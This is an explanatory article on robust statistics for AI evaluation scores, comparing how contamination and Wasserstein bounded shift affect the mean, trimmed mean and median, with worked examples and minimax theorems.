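# Contamination or Bounded Shift: Choosing Between Means, Trimmed Means and Medians in AI Evaluation

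## What do contamination and bounded shift assume?

Robust statistics deals with data containing errors. It matters for artificial intelligence because much of what people know about an AI system comes from averages over imperfect results. In an evaluation, a model attempts a set of tasks, and a program, a person or another model scores each attempt. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke behaviour that the developer prohibits, and report how often they succeed. In training, a reward signal scores each output, and highly scored outputs become more likely. Some of these numbers will be wrong, for example because a scoring script misreads an answer or a judge is slightly too generous to everyone. Whoever combines the numbers has to choose a kind of average, and the sensible choice depends on the errors they expect.

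Contamination is the assumption that a small fraction of the results may be wrong by any amount while the rest are exactly right. Bounded shift allows every result to be wrong, but only by a little on average.

Suppose a model plays five rounds of a simulated trading game with no top score, and earns 60, 68, 70, 72 and 80 points. The mean is the sum divided by the number of scores, which gives 70. The trimmed mean discards a fraction α of the scores at each end and averages what is left. With α at 20%, the 60 and the 80 go, and the average of 68, 70 and 72 is again 70. The median is the middle score once the scores are in order, also 70. (The three agree because these scores lie evenly around 70. In lopsided data they differ even when nothing is wrong.)

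The record could be damaged in different ways. A lost decimal point could turn 72.0 into 720, or the scoring program could add 2 extra points to every round.

| Record | Scores | Mean | Trimmed mean (α = 20%) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 60, 68, 70, 72, 80 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| One score replaced | 60, 68, 70, 720, 80 | 199.6 | 72.7 | 70 |
| Every score raised by 2 | 62, 70, 72, 74, 82 | 72 | 72 | 72 |

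The lost decimal point raises the mean far above any score the model earned. Trimming removes the 720, but the genuine 80 is then one of the middle three scores and raises the trimmed mean to 72.7. The median doesn't change, but this is partly luck. If the 60 had become 720 instead, the median would be 72.

The generous scoring program raises all three averages by exactly 2 points. Nothing in the record reveals the error, because a slightly better player could have earned the same five scores. Trimming doesn't correct the error because it isn't confined to a few bad scores that could be removed.

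### Contamination and replacement corruption

The standard form of contamination is a mixture:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εH

Here P is the distribution of true results, H can be any distribution, and Q is the distribution that the analyst's data come from. Each result from Q is a true result from P with probability 1 − ε and a false one from H with probability ε. With ε = 0.05, about 5 results in 100 are false, though the exact number varies from sample to sample and the analyst does not know which they are. The false results can also look plausible, such as a run of scores of 85, which no filter for strange values would catch.

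This is Peter Huber's model. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes his original version, in which P is a normal distribution (the bell curve), ε is a known constant and H is unknown.

Computer scientists often use a harsher model of contamination. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes an adversary who inspects n true results and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary values, where ε is below one half. The paper calls this strong contamination, though replacement corruption is a more descriptive name.

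The mixture only adds false results, whereas replacement can also remove true ones, which matters a lot in safety testing. Suppose a model did something dangerous in 5 of 100 runs, and ε is 0.05. Under the mixture, every outcome keeps at least 95% of its probability under P, so dangerous runs must still make up at least 0.95 × 5% = 4.75% of Q, whatever H is. Under replacement, the adversary can replace exactly the 5 dangerous runs with harmless ones, so that the record shows 100 harmless runs.

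The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Equivalently, it is the smallest probability that a true result and its recorded result differ, over all ways of pairing them. Blanchet and colleagues note that replacing up to εn results amounts to keeping the recorded sample within total variation distance ε of the true one. Every Huber mixture also lies within distance ε of the truth, but not every distribution within that distance is a Huber mixture. In the example of the vanished dangerous runs, going from 5% dangerous runs to none is a change of only 0.05 in total variation, yet no mixture with ε = 0.05 can produce it. *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (Chao and Dobriban, 2023) describes total variation perturbations as corresponding to Huber's model, which is true only loosely.

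Huber's false results also come from a distribution fixed before anyone draws the data, whereas the replacing adversary sees the data first. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) lists seeing the data and removing true results as extra powers. Seeing the data may matter less than it seems, since *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) shows that Huber's model is equivalent to a variant whose adversary sees the sample. The same paper treats pure removal as a separate model, subtractive contamination, in which some true results disappear and nothing replaces them. This could happen in an evaluation without any adversary, for instance if the log omits runs that time out and hard tasks time out more often.

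### Bounded shift and the Wasserstein distance

Bounded shift limits how far results move, but not how many of them move. The shift is usually measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution of results into another.

Suppose the true scores are 60, 70 and 80, and the recorded scores, in file order, are 70, 80 and 63. Matching them in file order gives moves of 10, 10 and 17 points, an average of about 12.3. Matching 60 with 63, 70 with 70 and 80 with 80 gives moves of 3, 0 and 0, an average of 1. No other matching has a smaller average, so the distance is 1. The distance doesn't depend on file order, which is appropriate because the mean, the trimmed mean and the median don't depend on it either.

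In general, for r equal to 1 or 2,

W_r(P, Q) = inf (E|X − Y|^r)^(1/r)

where X follows P, Y follows Q, and the infimum (the lowest attainable value) runs over all ways of pairing them. Bounded shift is the assumption that W_r(P, Q) ≤ ρ, for a budget ρ.

W1 averages the distances. W2 averages their squares and takes the root, so it is larger than W1 when scores move by different amounts. In the example, W1 is 1 and W2 is √(9/3), about 1.73. If each score had risen by 1 instead, to 61, 71 and 81, both would equal 1. A limit of ρ on W2 is therefore stricter than the same limit on W1. If a single error raises the top score of n results by d points and the others stay the same, W1 is d/n and W2 is d/√n. With 100 results and a limit of 1 point, the top score may rise by 100 points under W1 but by only 10 under W2.

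So neither version caps the error in each result. An adversary with a W1 budget may use all of it to shift one score, as long as the others don't change. But bounded shift does rule out unlimited errors.

The trading game shows how the two assumptions differ. The lost decimal point changes one result in five, so replacement corruption with ε = 0.2 allows it, but it moves the scores by 648/5 = 129.6 points on average, more than any modest budget ρ would allow. The generous scoring program needs a budget of only 2 points, but it makes every result wrong. Because ε is a fraction and ρ is in points, converting scores from a 0–100 scale to a 0–1 scale divides ρ by 100 and leaves ε unchanged.

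Chao and Dobriban distinguish three kinds of shift. In a constant shift, every result moves by the same amount, as with the scoring program. In an independent shift, each result moves by a rule that ignores the others, as when a judge favors long answers. In a joint shift, each result's movement may depend on the whole sample, as when a judge grades each answer relative to the rest of the batch. Joint shifts include independent ones, and independent shifts include constant ones, so a method that withstands joint shifts withstands all three.

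Both kinds of error can occur together. In *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, Pittas and Pensia (2024) study an adversary who first shifts all the data within a budget ρ and then replaces a fraction ε of them. Their example of the shift is a set of sensors, each miscalibrated in its own way. A panel of judges with different habits would be similar. This combined model is probably the most believable for real scores, but the analyst has to guess two numbers instead of one.

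### Where the assumptions come from

Huber's 1964 model became the standard one in robust statistics, but the field never entirely ignored small errors in all the data. *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971) bases its definition on the Prokhorov distance. Under this distance, two distributions are close if moving a small fraction of the probability anywhere, and the rest only a short way, turns one into the other, so it covers both kinds of error. Hampel distinguished them by name in a later paper, separating rounding and other "local inaccuracies" from "gross errors" such as wrong decimal points and copying mistakes.

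Donoho and Liu (1988), in *The "Automatic" Robustness of Minimum Distance Functionals*, made the choice of distance explicit. A minimum distance method picks, from a family of candidate distributions, the one closest to the data. They proved that such a method is automatically robust to whatever errors are small in the distance it uses. That distance need not be total variation, and Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, used the Wasserstein distance W1 instead. They reasoned that total variation allows only a fraction of outliers or deletions, while in many applications one might believe that all of the data are slightly off. The Wasserstein distance comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass as efficiently as possible.

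In *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance*, Dobriban (2025) credits that work and a paper by Liu and Loh with starting the study of estimation under Wasserstein errors. Because this literature is decades younger than Huber's, few of its problems have exact answers. Chao and Dobriban give a typical motivating example, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Each hospital's equipment slightly alters all of its images, and no single image is an outlier.

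### What counts as an error, and when it happens

Both assumptions are threat models, meaning that they state which errors are allowed, whether or not anyone intends them. The "adversary" is a device for finding the worst case. Chao and Dobriban say that their adversary includes natural causes, and *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* lists causes ranging from a data curator's mistakes to deliberate poisoning. With a threat model, an analyst can get a guarantee without listing every way a scoring pipeline might fail, but has to guard against errors that may never occur.

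A threat model is also meant for errors that nobody can go back and fix. In *Robust Processing and Learning*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) distinguish robustness, which tolerates uncertainty with a design fixed in advance, from adaptivity, which uses new information to reduce that uncertainty. If the log of the trading game still exists, someone should look up the round that scored 720 before debating whether to use the median. Collecting more results of the same kind does not replace this check. A judge who scores answers 2 points too high will still do so on the ten-thousandth answer. Diakonikolas and Kane likewise note that under replacement corruption, the error in general does not shrink to zero as the sample grows.

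Huber's contamination is a pattern of errors, whatever their cause, but machine learning researchers mostly use the word for test items that turn up in a model's training data. Test leakage is a clearer name for that. When a model recites a leaked answer and the script marks it correct, the record is accurate, and it misleads only someone who wants to know what the model can do on questions it has not seen. For that reader, leakage causes error, which could take either form. A few leaked items might turn a few failures into passes, which would be contamination in Huber's sense, or training text that resembles the whole test might raise every score slightly, which would be a bounded shift. Dobriban also uses the term "Wasserstein contaminations" for what are called bounded shifts above.

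Blanchet and colleagues draw a further distinction, based on time, between errors in data already collected and differences between the data and the conditions in which someone later uses the result. Suppose a coding benchmark has a faulty scoring script. Some recorded scores are then wrong, and a robust average tries to estimate the centre of the true scores. Now suppose the script works perfectly, but the benchmark is all in Python and the users write Rust. Every recorded score is right, so the analyst has no errors to correct and must instead guard against future conditions that differ from the test. Distributionally robust optimization does this by choosing the decision whose worst result, over all distributions near the observed one, is least bad.

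Blanchet and colleagues call that approach pessimistic and classical robust statistics optimistic, because a statistician who acts after the damage can try to undo it. The two are easy to confuse because both literatures use the Wasserstein distance. A trimmed mean may handle the faulty script well, but it would not help the users who write Rust.

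## How far can each error move a mean, a trimmed mean and a median?

In the trading game, one lost decimal point raised the mean by 129.6 points, while a scoring program that marked too high raised all three averages by 2. Other errors could do more damage, so a fair comparison needs the worst error that each assumption allows. Maximum bias is the largest error that a given amount of corruption can cause when data are unlimited. Unlimited data remove sampling error, so any error that remains comes from the corruption. *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* (2024) gives a curve of maximum bias against ε, adapted from a textbook by Huber and Ronchetti. A similar curve can be drawn for the shift budget ρ.

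We assume that the true scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their mean, trimmed mean and median are all 0, so any other value is an error, measured in standard deviations. If a test's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an error of 0.14 is 1.4 points. Below, Φ(x) is the probability that a true score falls below x, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and φ is the height of the bell curve.

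Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025) note in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* that the trimmed mean is the mean when nothing is trimmed and a median when as much as possible is trimmed. As this suggests, its errors lie between those of the mean and the median.

### Contamination

In Huber's mixture the false scores have weight ε and the true scores average 0, so the mean of the record is ε times the mean of the false scores. If ε is 0.1, the mean is 100 when every false score is 1,000 and 100,000 when every false score is a million. The mean's error therefore has no bound, however small ε is, because the false scores can always be larger.

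The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of wrong results that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean it is 0. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) relates this to maximum bias, noting that an estimate of the centre becomes useless once its maximum bias tends to infinity. With the trading game's five scores, it takes one bad score to ruin the mean, two to ruin the 20% trimmed mean and three to ruin the median.

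To find the median's maximum bias, suppose an adversary wants the median as high as possible. Whatever the false scores are, at least a fraction (1 − ε)Φ(x) of the record lies below x, because the true scores alone contribute that much. By putting all the false scores far to the right, the adversary keeps the fraction down to this minimum at every x that matters. *Robust Lambda-quantiles and extremal distributions* (2024) proves a general rule that applies here. A quantile is the score below which a given share of the results falls, so the median is the 50% quantile. To find the highest value that a quantile can take over a set of distributions, one takes the smallest probability of falling below each x that the set allows, and reads the quantile off that function. The worst median b therefore solves

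(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, which gives b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

*Short course on robust statistics* (2025) derives the same formula. With ε = 0.1, the fraction in brackets is 1/1.8, or about 0.556, and the error b is 0.14. False scores of 3 and 3 million have the same effect, because only the number of false scores above the middle matters. The error rises to 0.32 at ε = 0.2 and 0.97 at ε = 0.4. It becomes unbounded when false scores make up half the record, so the median's breakdown point is 1/2.

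The trimmed mean averages all the quantiles from α to 1 − α. When the false scores lie far to the right, the true scores fill the lowest 1 − ε of the record, and the record's quantile at u is Φ⁻¹(u/(1 − ε)). Averaging these gives

(1/(1 − 2α)) ∫ Φ⁻¹(u/(1 − ε)) du, with u running from α to 1 − α.

For the normal distribution this integral has an exact form:

((1 − ε)/(1 − 2α)) × [φ(Φ⁻¹(α/(1 − ε))) − φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − α)/(1 − ε)))]

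With α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the two heights of the bell curve are 0.298 and 0.189. Their difference, multiplied by 0.9/0.6, is about 0.16.

That error arises because trimming discards more true scores from the bottom than from the top. Half of the top 20% of the record is false scores, while the bottom 20% is all true ones. Trimming removes every false score, but the remaining scores run from the 22nd to the 89th percentile of the true scores, when they should run from the 20th to the 80th.

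If ε exceeds α, some false scores survive the trimming and can be as large as the adversary likes. The trimmed mean's breakdown point is therefore α. With α = 0.2, its maximum bias is 0.075 at ε = 0.05, against 0.066 for the median. It rises only to 0.42 at ε = 0.2, but just above 0.2 it has no bound.

Replacement corruption is worse than Huber's mixture because the adversary can also remove true scores from the bottom. The fraction of the record below x can then fall to Φ(x) − ε, so the worst median b satisfies Φ(b) − ε = 1/2. For ε = 0.1, the worst median is 0.25, and the same calculation gives 0.29 for the 20% trimmed mean. Both are nearly double the figures for Huber's mixture.

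### Bounded shift

Now suppose the W1 distance between true and recorded scores is at most ρ. Pair each true score X with a recorded score Y so that the average of |Y − X| is as small as possible. That average is the W1 distance. The difference between the two means is the average of Y − X, which can't exceed the average of |Y − X|. So the mean moves at most ρ, and it moves exactly ρ if every score rises by ρ. Zhu and colleagues call mean estimation trivial under this assumption for the same reason.

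The error bar around the mean has no such protection. Pittas and Pensia describe an adversary who raises one of n scores by ρn/2 and lowers another by the same amount. This leaves the mean unchanged but increases the variance by about ρ²n/2. With 10,000 scores and ρ = 0.1, the two scores move by 500 each and the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 7. An analyst who computes a standard error from the altered scores will report a nearly correct mean with an error bar about seven times too wide.

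For the trimmed mean, it helps to write the distance in terms of quantiles. Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity*, give the formula, which for W1 is

W1(P, Q) = ∫ |P⁻¹(u) − Q⁻¹(u)| du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Here P⁻¹(u) and Q⁻¹(u) are the quantiles of the true and recorded scores. In words, the cheapest pairing matches lowest with lowest, and so on up to highest with highest, as in the earlier example with three scores. The bound then takes three steps:

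1. The trimmed mean changes by 1/(1 − 2α) times the integral of Q⁻¹(u) − P⁻¹(u) from α to 1 − α.
2. That integral is no larger than the integral of |Q⁻¹(u) − P⁻¹(u)| over the same range, since gains and losses can no longer cancel.
3. Extending the range to run from 0 to 1 can only add to the integral, and the result is W1(P, Q), which is at most ρ.

The trimmed mean moves at most ρ/(1 − 2α). The proof holds for any distribution of scores. With α = 0.2, the limit is 1.67ρ, or 0.017 when ρ is 0.01. When scores are normally distributed and ρ is this small, an adversary can reach the limit by shifting only scores that survive the trimming, for example by slightly raising the lowest of them. Each surviving score has more weight than it would in the mean because fewer scores are averaged.

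Raising the breakdown point also increases how far a shift can move the trimmed mean. Trimming 5% at each end withstands 5% contamination, and a shift can move the result by up to 1.11ρ. Trimming 40% at each end withstands 40% contamination but raises that limit to 5ρ. The limit grows without bound as α approaches one half, where the trimmed mean becomes the median.

In the trading game, an adversary with a budget of 2 points per score on average can distribute 10 points of change among five scores. Suppose the true scores are 60, 68, 70, 72 and 80. Raising the 70 by 6 and the 72 by 4 gives 60, 68, 76, 76 and 80. The mean rises from 70 to 72 and the trimmed mean from 70 to 73.3, but the median rises from 70 to 76, which is three times the average budget.

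With normal scores the calculation is similar. To raise the median from 0 to m, the adversary needs half of the scores to be at m or above. Half of them are already above 0, so it is enough to take those between 0 and m and lift them to m. A score at x has to travel m − x. If f is the density at the median, meaning the share of scores per unit of distance there, the average movement over the whole record is about

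∫ (m − x) f dx = f m²/2, with x running from 0 to m.

Setting this equal to ρ gives m = √(2ρ/f). For the standard normal distribution, f is about 0.4, so an adversary with a budget of 0.01 can move the median by about 0.22. To do this, the adversary changes about 9% of the scores, by 0.11 on average.

The median's error grows with the square root of the budget ρ, so small budgets cause disproportionately large errors. Cutting ρ to a quarter only halves the error. At ρ = 0.01 the error is 22 times the budget, and at ρ = 0.0001 it is 224 times. Researchers in finance, who call a quantile of losses Value-at-Risk, have known the exact worst cases for quantiles for some time. Liu and colleagues credit a 2022 paper with explicit formulas for these worst cases over all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance.

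Lai and Bayraktar (2018), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, reach the same ranking by a different method. Their attacker sees a fixed dataset and may alter every number in it, within a budget that limits the average change. They calculate how far an estimate moves per unit of budget as the budget shrinks to zero. This rate is 1 for the mean and 1/(1 − 2α) for the trimmed mean. For any weighted average of the sorted scores, it is n times the largest weight. The median of an odd number of scores puts all its weight on one score, so its rate is n. With 1,001 scores, a tiny budget can move the median by 1,001 times the budget. Once the middle score reaches its neighbour, the attacker has to push two scores, then three, which is why the error of a large sample's median grows roughly with the square root of the budget.

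### The six results together

| Average | Contamination (ε = 0.1) | Bounded shift in W1 (ρ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | No bound | ρ = 0.010 |
| Trimmed mean (α = 20%) | About 0.16 | At most ρ/(1 − 2α) = 0.017 |
| Median | Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))) = 0.14 | About √(2ρ/f) = 0.22 |

The ranking under bounded shift is the reverse of the ranking under contamination, with the trimmed mean second in both. The two columns can't be compared because ε is a fraction and ρ is a distance, so there is no basis for equating 10% contamination with a shift of 0.01.

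Contamination can move the median only about 0.02 less than the trimmed mean, while a bounded shift can move it about 0.2 more. This matters when both errors occur together, a case that *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) studies. Suppose the false scores are mixed in as in Huber's model, with the same ε and ρ as in the table. There is still no limit to how far the mean can move. For the trimmed mean, the shift adds at most (1 − ε)ρ/(1 − 2α), or 0.015, for a total of about 0.18. For the median, contamination moves the middle of the record to 0.14, and the adversary can then push the scores just above that point, for a total of about 0.37. By this calculation, the median has the smaller worst case only if ρ is below about 0.0001 standard deviations, a precision that few scoring procedures reach.

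Real samples add sampling error to all of these figures. For normal scores without corruption, the mean of 100 results has a standard error of 0.10, and the variance formula in *Short course on robust statistics* gives the median a standard error of 0.125. A shift bias of 0.01 in the mean would be too small to notice next to these errors, but a bias of 0.22 in the median would be noticeable. With 10,000 results, both standard errors fall by a factor of ten while the biases stay the same, so the choice between assumptions matters more for large evaluations.

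### What softens the case against the median

The attack on the median moves a few scores much further than ρ. If no single score may move by more than ρ, the median, like the mean, moves by at most ρ. This is because raising every score by ρ raises the median by exactly ρ, and no permitted change can raise any score further.

The same is true if all scores move by the same amount, as with the generous scoring program. The worst joint shift that Chao and Dobriban find for the sample mean is of this kind: an adversary moves every score equally, in the direction of the mean's existing error. Switching from the median to the mean would not reduce how far such a shift moves the estimate.

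In between, the result depends on the largest single movement. If the average movement is at most 0.01 and no score moves by more than 0.05, the median can move by at most 0.05 instead of 0.22. An analyst who can't limit individual movements may still be able to limit W2, which penalises long movements more heavily. The adversary must then keep the average squared movement, f m³/3, within ρ². With ρ = 0.01, the median can move by about 0.09. Lai and Bayraktar's rate for the trimmed mean also improves, falling from 1.67 to 1.29, when the limit applies to squared movements.

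An error can move only the scores near the middle without a deliberate attacker, even if the scores are independent. One of Chao and Dobriban's examples of an independent shift raises only the scores above the true centre, and the attack on the median is a more selective rule of the same type. Ordinary grading habits can also produce the worst case for the median. If a grader raises near misses to the pass mark, and the pass mark is slightly above the median, the scores just above the median move up to the mark and the rest don't change. This depends on where the pass mark falls, though, and most grading errors will be less concentrated on those scores.

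How far the median moves also depends on the shape of the score distribution. A normal distribution has many scores near the median, and an adversary has to move them all to shift it. If a benchmark consists of very easy and very hard tasks, few scores lie near the median. When the density there is a tenth of its value under a normal distribution, the same small budget moves the median about three times as far. Contamination also becomes more harmful, because a few false scores on one side are enough to move the median across the sparse middle.

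### Skewed scores

So far all three averages have had the same true value, but they usually differ when scores are skewed. Suppose the time a model takes per task follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 hour, so most tasks are quick and a few take very long. The median is then ln 2, or 0.69 hours, and the 20% trimmed mean is 0.76 hours. The standard deviation is 1, as in the earlier calculations, so the median is 0.31 standard deviations below the mean. This gap is larger than the distance either contamination or bounded shift could move the median in the table.

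*Robust estimations from distribution structures* (2024) recalls an early result that, under certain assumptions, bounds this gap between the median and the mean in units of scale. In a simple version, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, the two differ by at most one standard deviation. The distance from the mean to the median is at most the average distance of the scores from the median. Because the median minimises that average, that average is no larger than the average distance from the mean, which is at most one standard deviation. This bound is loose for skewed scores, but it rules out arbitrarily large disagreement.

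Someone who wants the mean but fears outliers can trim less. Oliveira and colleagues treat the trimmed mean as an estimate of the mean and don't assume symmetry. Their rule discards slightly more results at each end than the number that may be corrupted. With 1,000 results, ε = 0.05 and a 1% chance of failure, it discards 56 at each end. On the exponential task times, a trimmed mean with that α would be 0.88 hours, much closer to the mean of 1 hour than the 20% trimmed mean is. More data won't remove the remaining bias if α stays the same.

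Whether the gap between the mean and the median is an error depends on the question. A company that pays for computing time by the hour and plans to run 10,000 such tasks should expect to pay for about 10,000 hours. Multiplying the median by the number of tasks would give 6,900 hours, an underestimate of 31%, even though the record contains no mistakes. The median is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a typical task will finish within 45 minutes.

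## Which estimator is provably best under each assumption?

Comparing the mean, trimmed mean and median doesn't show whether some other estimator would beat all three. Minimax theorems settle this by identifying the estimator with the smallest worst-case error under a given assumption about the errors in the data. That estimator is optimal in the sense that no other guarantees a smaller error, but it may still be inaccurate. For example, if a judge may have marked every answer up to 2 points too high or too low, no calculation on the marks can guarantee an error below 2 points.

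The theorems also use different measures of error. Some use only bias with unlimited data, some only variance, and some the average squared error, which combines bias and variance. An estimator that is best by one measure may not be best by another.

### Why no estimator beats the median's bias

Huber showed in a 1964 paper that the median has the smallest maximum bias under contamination when the true scores are normal. Another result in the same paper supports a different estimator.

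With a standard deviation of 1 and ε = 0.1, contamination can move the median by b = 0.14. An adversary can then produce a single record that fits both a model with a true mean of 0 and a model with a true mean of 2b, or 0.28. The record's density is 0.9 times the first model's bell curve to the left of b and 0.9 times the second model's to the right. This is the higher of the two scaled curves at every point, so 90% of the record's weight can be true scores from either model, with false scores making up the rest. The total weight is exactly 1 because b solves (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2.

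An estimator gives only one answer for this record, and the two possible truths are 0.28 apart, so the answer must be at least 0.14 from one of them. The median is halfway between them, so its error is 0.14 in either case, and no estimator can guarantee a smaller error. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, presents the same proof with one truth and two records, one centred b above the truth and the other b below it.

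Collecting more data doesn't help distinguish the two models, because the record would still fit both. On a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, models with true averages of 70 and 72.8 could produce identical records no matter how many scores are collected.

For small ε, b is close to 1.25ε, so the remaining error is about 1.25σε, where σ is the standard deviation. This is the floor of order σε that appears throughout robust statistics. The median's sampling error is about 1.25σ/√n, which equals the floor when n = 1/ε². Sampling error therefore drops below the floor after roughly 100 results if 10% of scores are false, and after about 10,000 if 1% are false.

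### Huber's loss and symmetric contamination

Huber's other result concerns variance. It assumes that the false scores lie symmetrically around the true centre, so the usual robust averages have no bias. The quality of an estimate then depends on how much it varies from sample to sample.

The best estimator by this measure is the value t that minimises the total of L(x − t) over all the scores x, where

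L(d) = d²/2 if |d| ≤ k, and k|d| − k²/2 otherwise.

This is Huber's loss, which grows like squared loss for scores near t and like absolute loss for distant scores. Minimizing squared loss alone would give the mean, and minimizing absolute loss alone would give the median. At the minimum of Huber's loss, the distances from t to the scores above it have the same sum as the distances to the scores below it, with every distance capped at k.

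In the trading game with the lost decimal point, the scores were 60, 68, 70, 720 and 80. With a cap of 8 points, the estimate is 72.7. The 720 counts as 8 points above the estimate and the 60 as 8 points below, so they cancel, and the other three scores average 72.7. The 20% trimmed mean was also 72.7.

The right cap depends on ε through the equation 2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε), where k is the cap in standard deviations. The equation gives k = 1.14 at ε = 0.1 and k = 1.95 at ε = 0.01, so an analyst who expects fewer false scores can set a looser cap.

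To prove the theorem, Huber looked for the symmetric contamination for which the best estimator has the largest variance. The resulting distribution is normal in the middle and has exponential tails beyond k. Its maximum likelihood estimator is the one with Huber's loss, so no other estimator has a smaller variance under that distribution. Huber then showed that no other symmetric contamination gives this estimator a larger variance.

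For ε = 0.1 and a true standard deviation of 1, Huber's estimator has a worst-case variance of 1.49/n. The figure is 1.50/n for the 20% trimmed mean and 1.94/n for the median, while the mean's variance has no bound. The median therefore needs 30% more results to match the worst-case precision of Huber's estimator. A trimmed mean with α at about 16% matches that precision exactly.

Symmetry is a strong assumption, though. A lost decimal point only raises a score, and a script that crashes on long answers probably only lowers them. If all the false scores lie far to one side, Huber's estimator has a bias of 0.17, compared with 0.14 for the median. Huber's estimator still varies less than the median, so the better choice depends on the sample size. By the usual large-sample formulas, the squared bias plus the variance is slightly lower for Huber's estimator with fewer than about 50 results,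 and lower for the median with more.

### The floor depends on the tails

Both of Huber's results start from normal scores. Prasadan and Neykov (2024), in *Information theoretic limits of robust sub-Gaussian mean estimation under star-shaped constraints*, also assume normal noise and find a floor of order σ²ε² in squared error, or σε in the units of the scores. They assume the analyst knows a bounded set that contains the mean. Knowing this can reduce the sampling error, but in general it doesn't remove the floor.

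The error floor is much higher when the analyst knows less about the true scores. Peng, Prasadan and Neykov (2026) assume only that the variance is finite. Under that assumption, the floor in squared error rises to order εσ², or √ε × σ in the original units. With ε = 0.01, the floor is about a tenth of a standard deviation instead of about a hundredth.

This is because false scores can look like a genuine tail. Suppose 1 result in 100 lies ten standard deviations above the rest. Those results might be false, or they might be real but rare, such as a few tasks on which an agent runs for days. If they are real, they raise the mean by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 standard deviations, and the variance stays moderate. The data are the same in both cases, so every estimator has an error of at least 0.05 standard deviations in one of them. An analyst who knew that the scores were normal could rule out the genuine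 tail. Peng and colleagues find that the floor on squared error returns to order ε²σ² when the noise distribution is known.

Between these extremes, the floor changes gradually. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator* (2025) gives the order of the floor for sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Pittas and Pensia give it for distributions with a known variance and a limit on a higher moment, such as the average fourth power of the distance from the mean.

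| What the analyst knows about the true scores | Order of the floor (σ = 1) | Value at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | ε | 0.010 |
| Tails no heavier than normal | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 |
| Bounded fourth moment | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 |
| Bounded variance only | √ε | 0.100 |

These values leave out constant factors, such as the 1.25 for normal scores.

According to *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator*, the trimmed mean is optimal for the sub-Gaussian class but suboptimal for exactly normal data. The amount of trimming explains why this seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which the 20% trimmed mean had nearly the same bias as the median. An analyst who wants a guarantee for every light-tailed distribution, including lopsided ones, should trim little more than the fraction of scores that may be false. With α equal to ε, the formula for normal scores gives a maximum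 bias of 0.113 at ε = 0.05 (1.7 times the median's) and 0.027 at ε = 0.01 (2.1 times the median's). The ratio keeps growing as ε shrinks, but so slowly that it rarely matters in practice.

### Under bounded shift, the mean is exactly minimax

Chao and Dobriban's theorem covers n independent results from a distribution of unknown shape, with an unknown mean θ and a variance of at most σ². The shift is at most ρ in W2, and the error is the average squared distance from θ. Under these conditions the sample mean is exactly minimax, not just within a constant factor of the best, for every ρ and for all three kinds of shift introduced earlier.

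The formulas below give the worst average squared error, which statisticians call the risk. The last two columns give its square root when σ is 10 points and ρ is 2 points.

| Kind of shift | Risk of the mean | Root risk, 30 tasks | Root risk, 3,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | σ²/n | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Constant | ρ² + σ²/n | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Independent | ρ² + σ²/(n − 1), if ρ > σ/(n − 1) | 2.7 | 2.0 |
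| Joint | (ρ + σ/√n)² | 3.8 | 2.2 |

For an independent shift with ρ at or below σ/(n − 1), the risk is (ρ + σ)²/n. In the 30-task example, this would apply only to budgets below 0.34 points.

Using a hundred times as many tasks almost eliminates the sampling error, but the shift still leaves an error of about 2 points. The mean is optimal in both columns. If different judges score two models, each with this budget, even 3,000 tasks per model don't guarantee that models 3 points apart will be ranked correctly, because the two errors may be in opposite directions.

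The proof shows that the mean's risk is never larger than the formula and that no estimator can have a smaller worst-case risk.

For a constant shift, the first half is immediate, since the shift adds at most ρ² to the usual squared error of σ²/n.

With an independent shift, the adversary can either move all the scores the same way or stretch them away from their centre. Stretching only increases the variance, and averaging divides the variance by n. The adversary therefore spends most of the budget on moving the scores. If s is the part spent on stretching, the risk is at most

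ρ² − s² + (σ + s)²/n,

which is largest at s = σ/(n − 1). Putting that value back into the expression gives the formula in the table. With 30 tasks, s is only 0.34 of the 2 points.

A joint shift is worse because the adversary sees the whole sample and can make a bad sample worse. The error of the recorded mean is the sampling error plus the average movement. The sampling error has a root-mean-square size of σ/√n, and the average movement has one of at most ρ, so together they can't exceed ρ + σ/√n. The adversary reaches this limit by moving every score by

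ρ(√n/σ)(X̄ − θ),

where X̄ is the mean of the true scores in the sample. This multiplies the sampling error by 1 + ρ√n/σ, or 2.1 in the example. If the 30 sampled scores happen to average 1 point above θ, the adversary raises each of them by a further 1.1 points. If they happen to average exactly θ, the adversary leaves them alone and saves the budget for unluckier samples.

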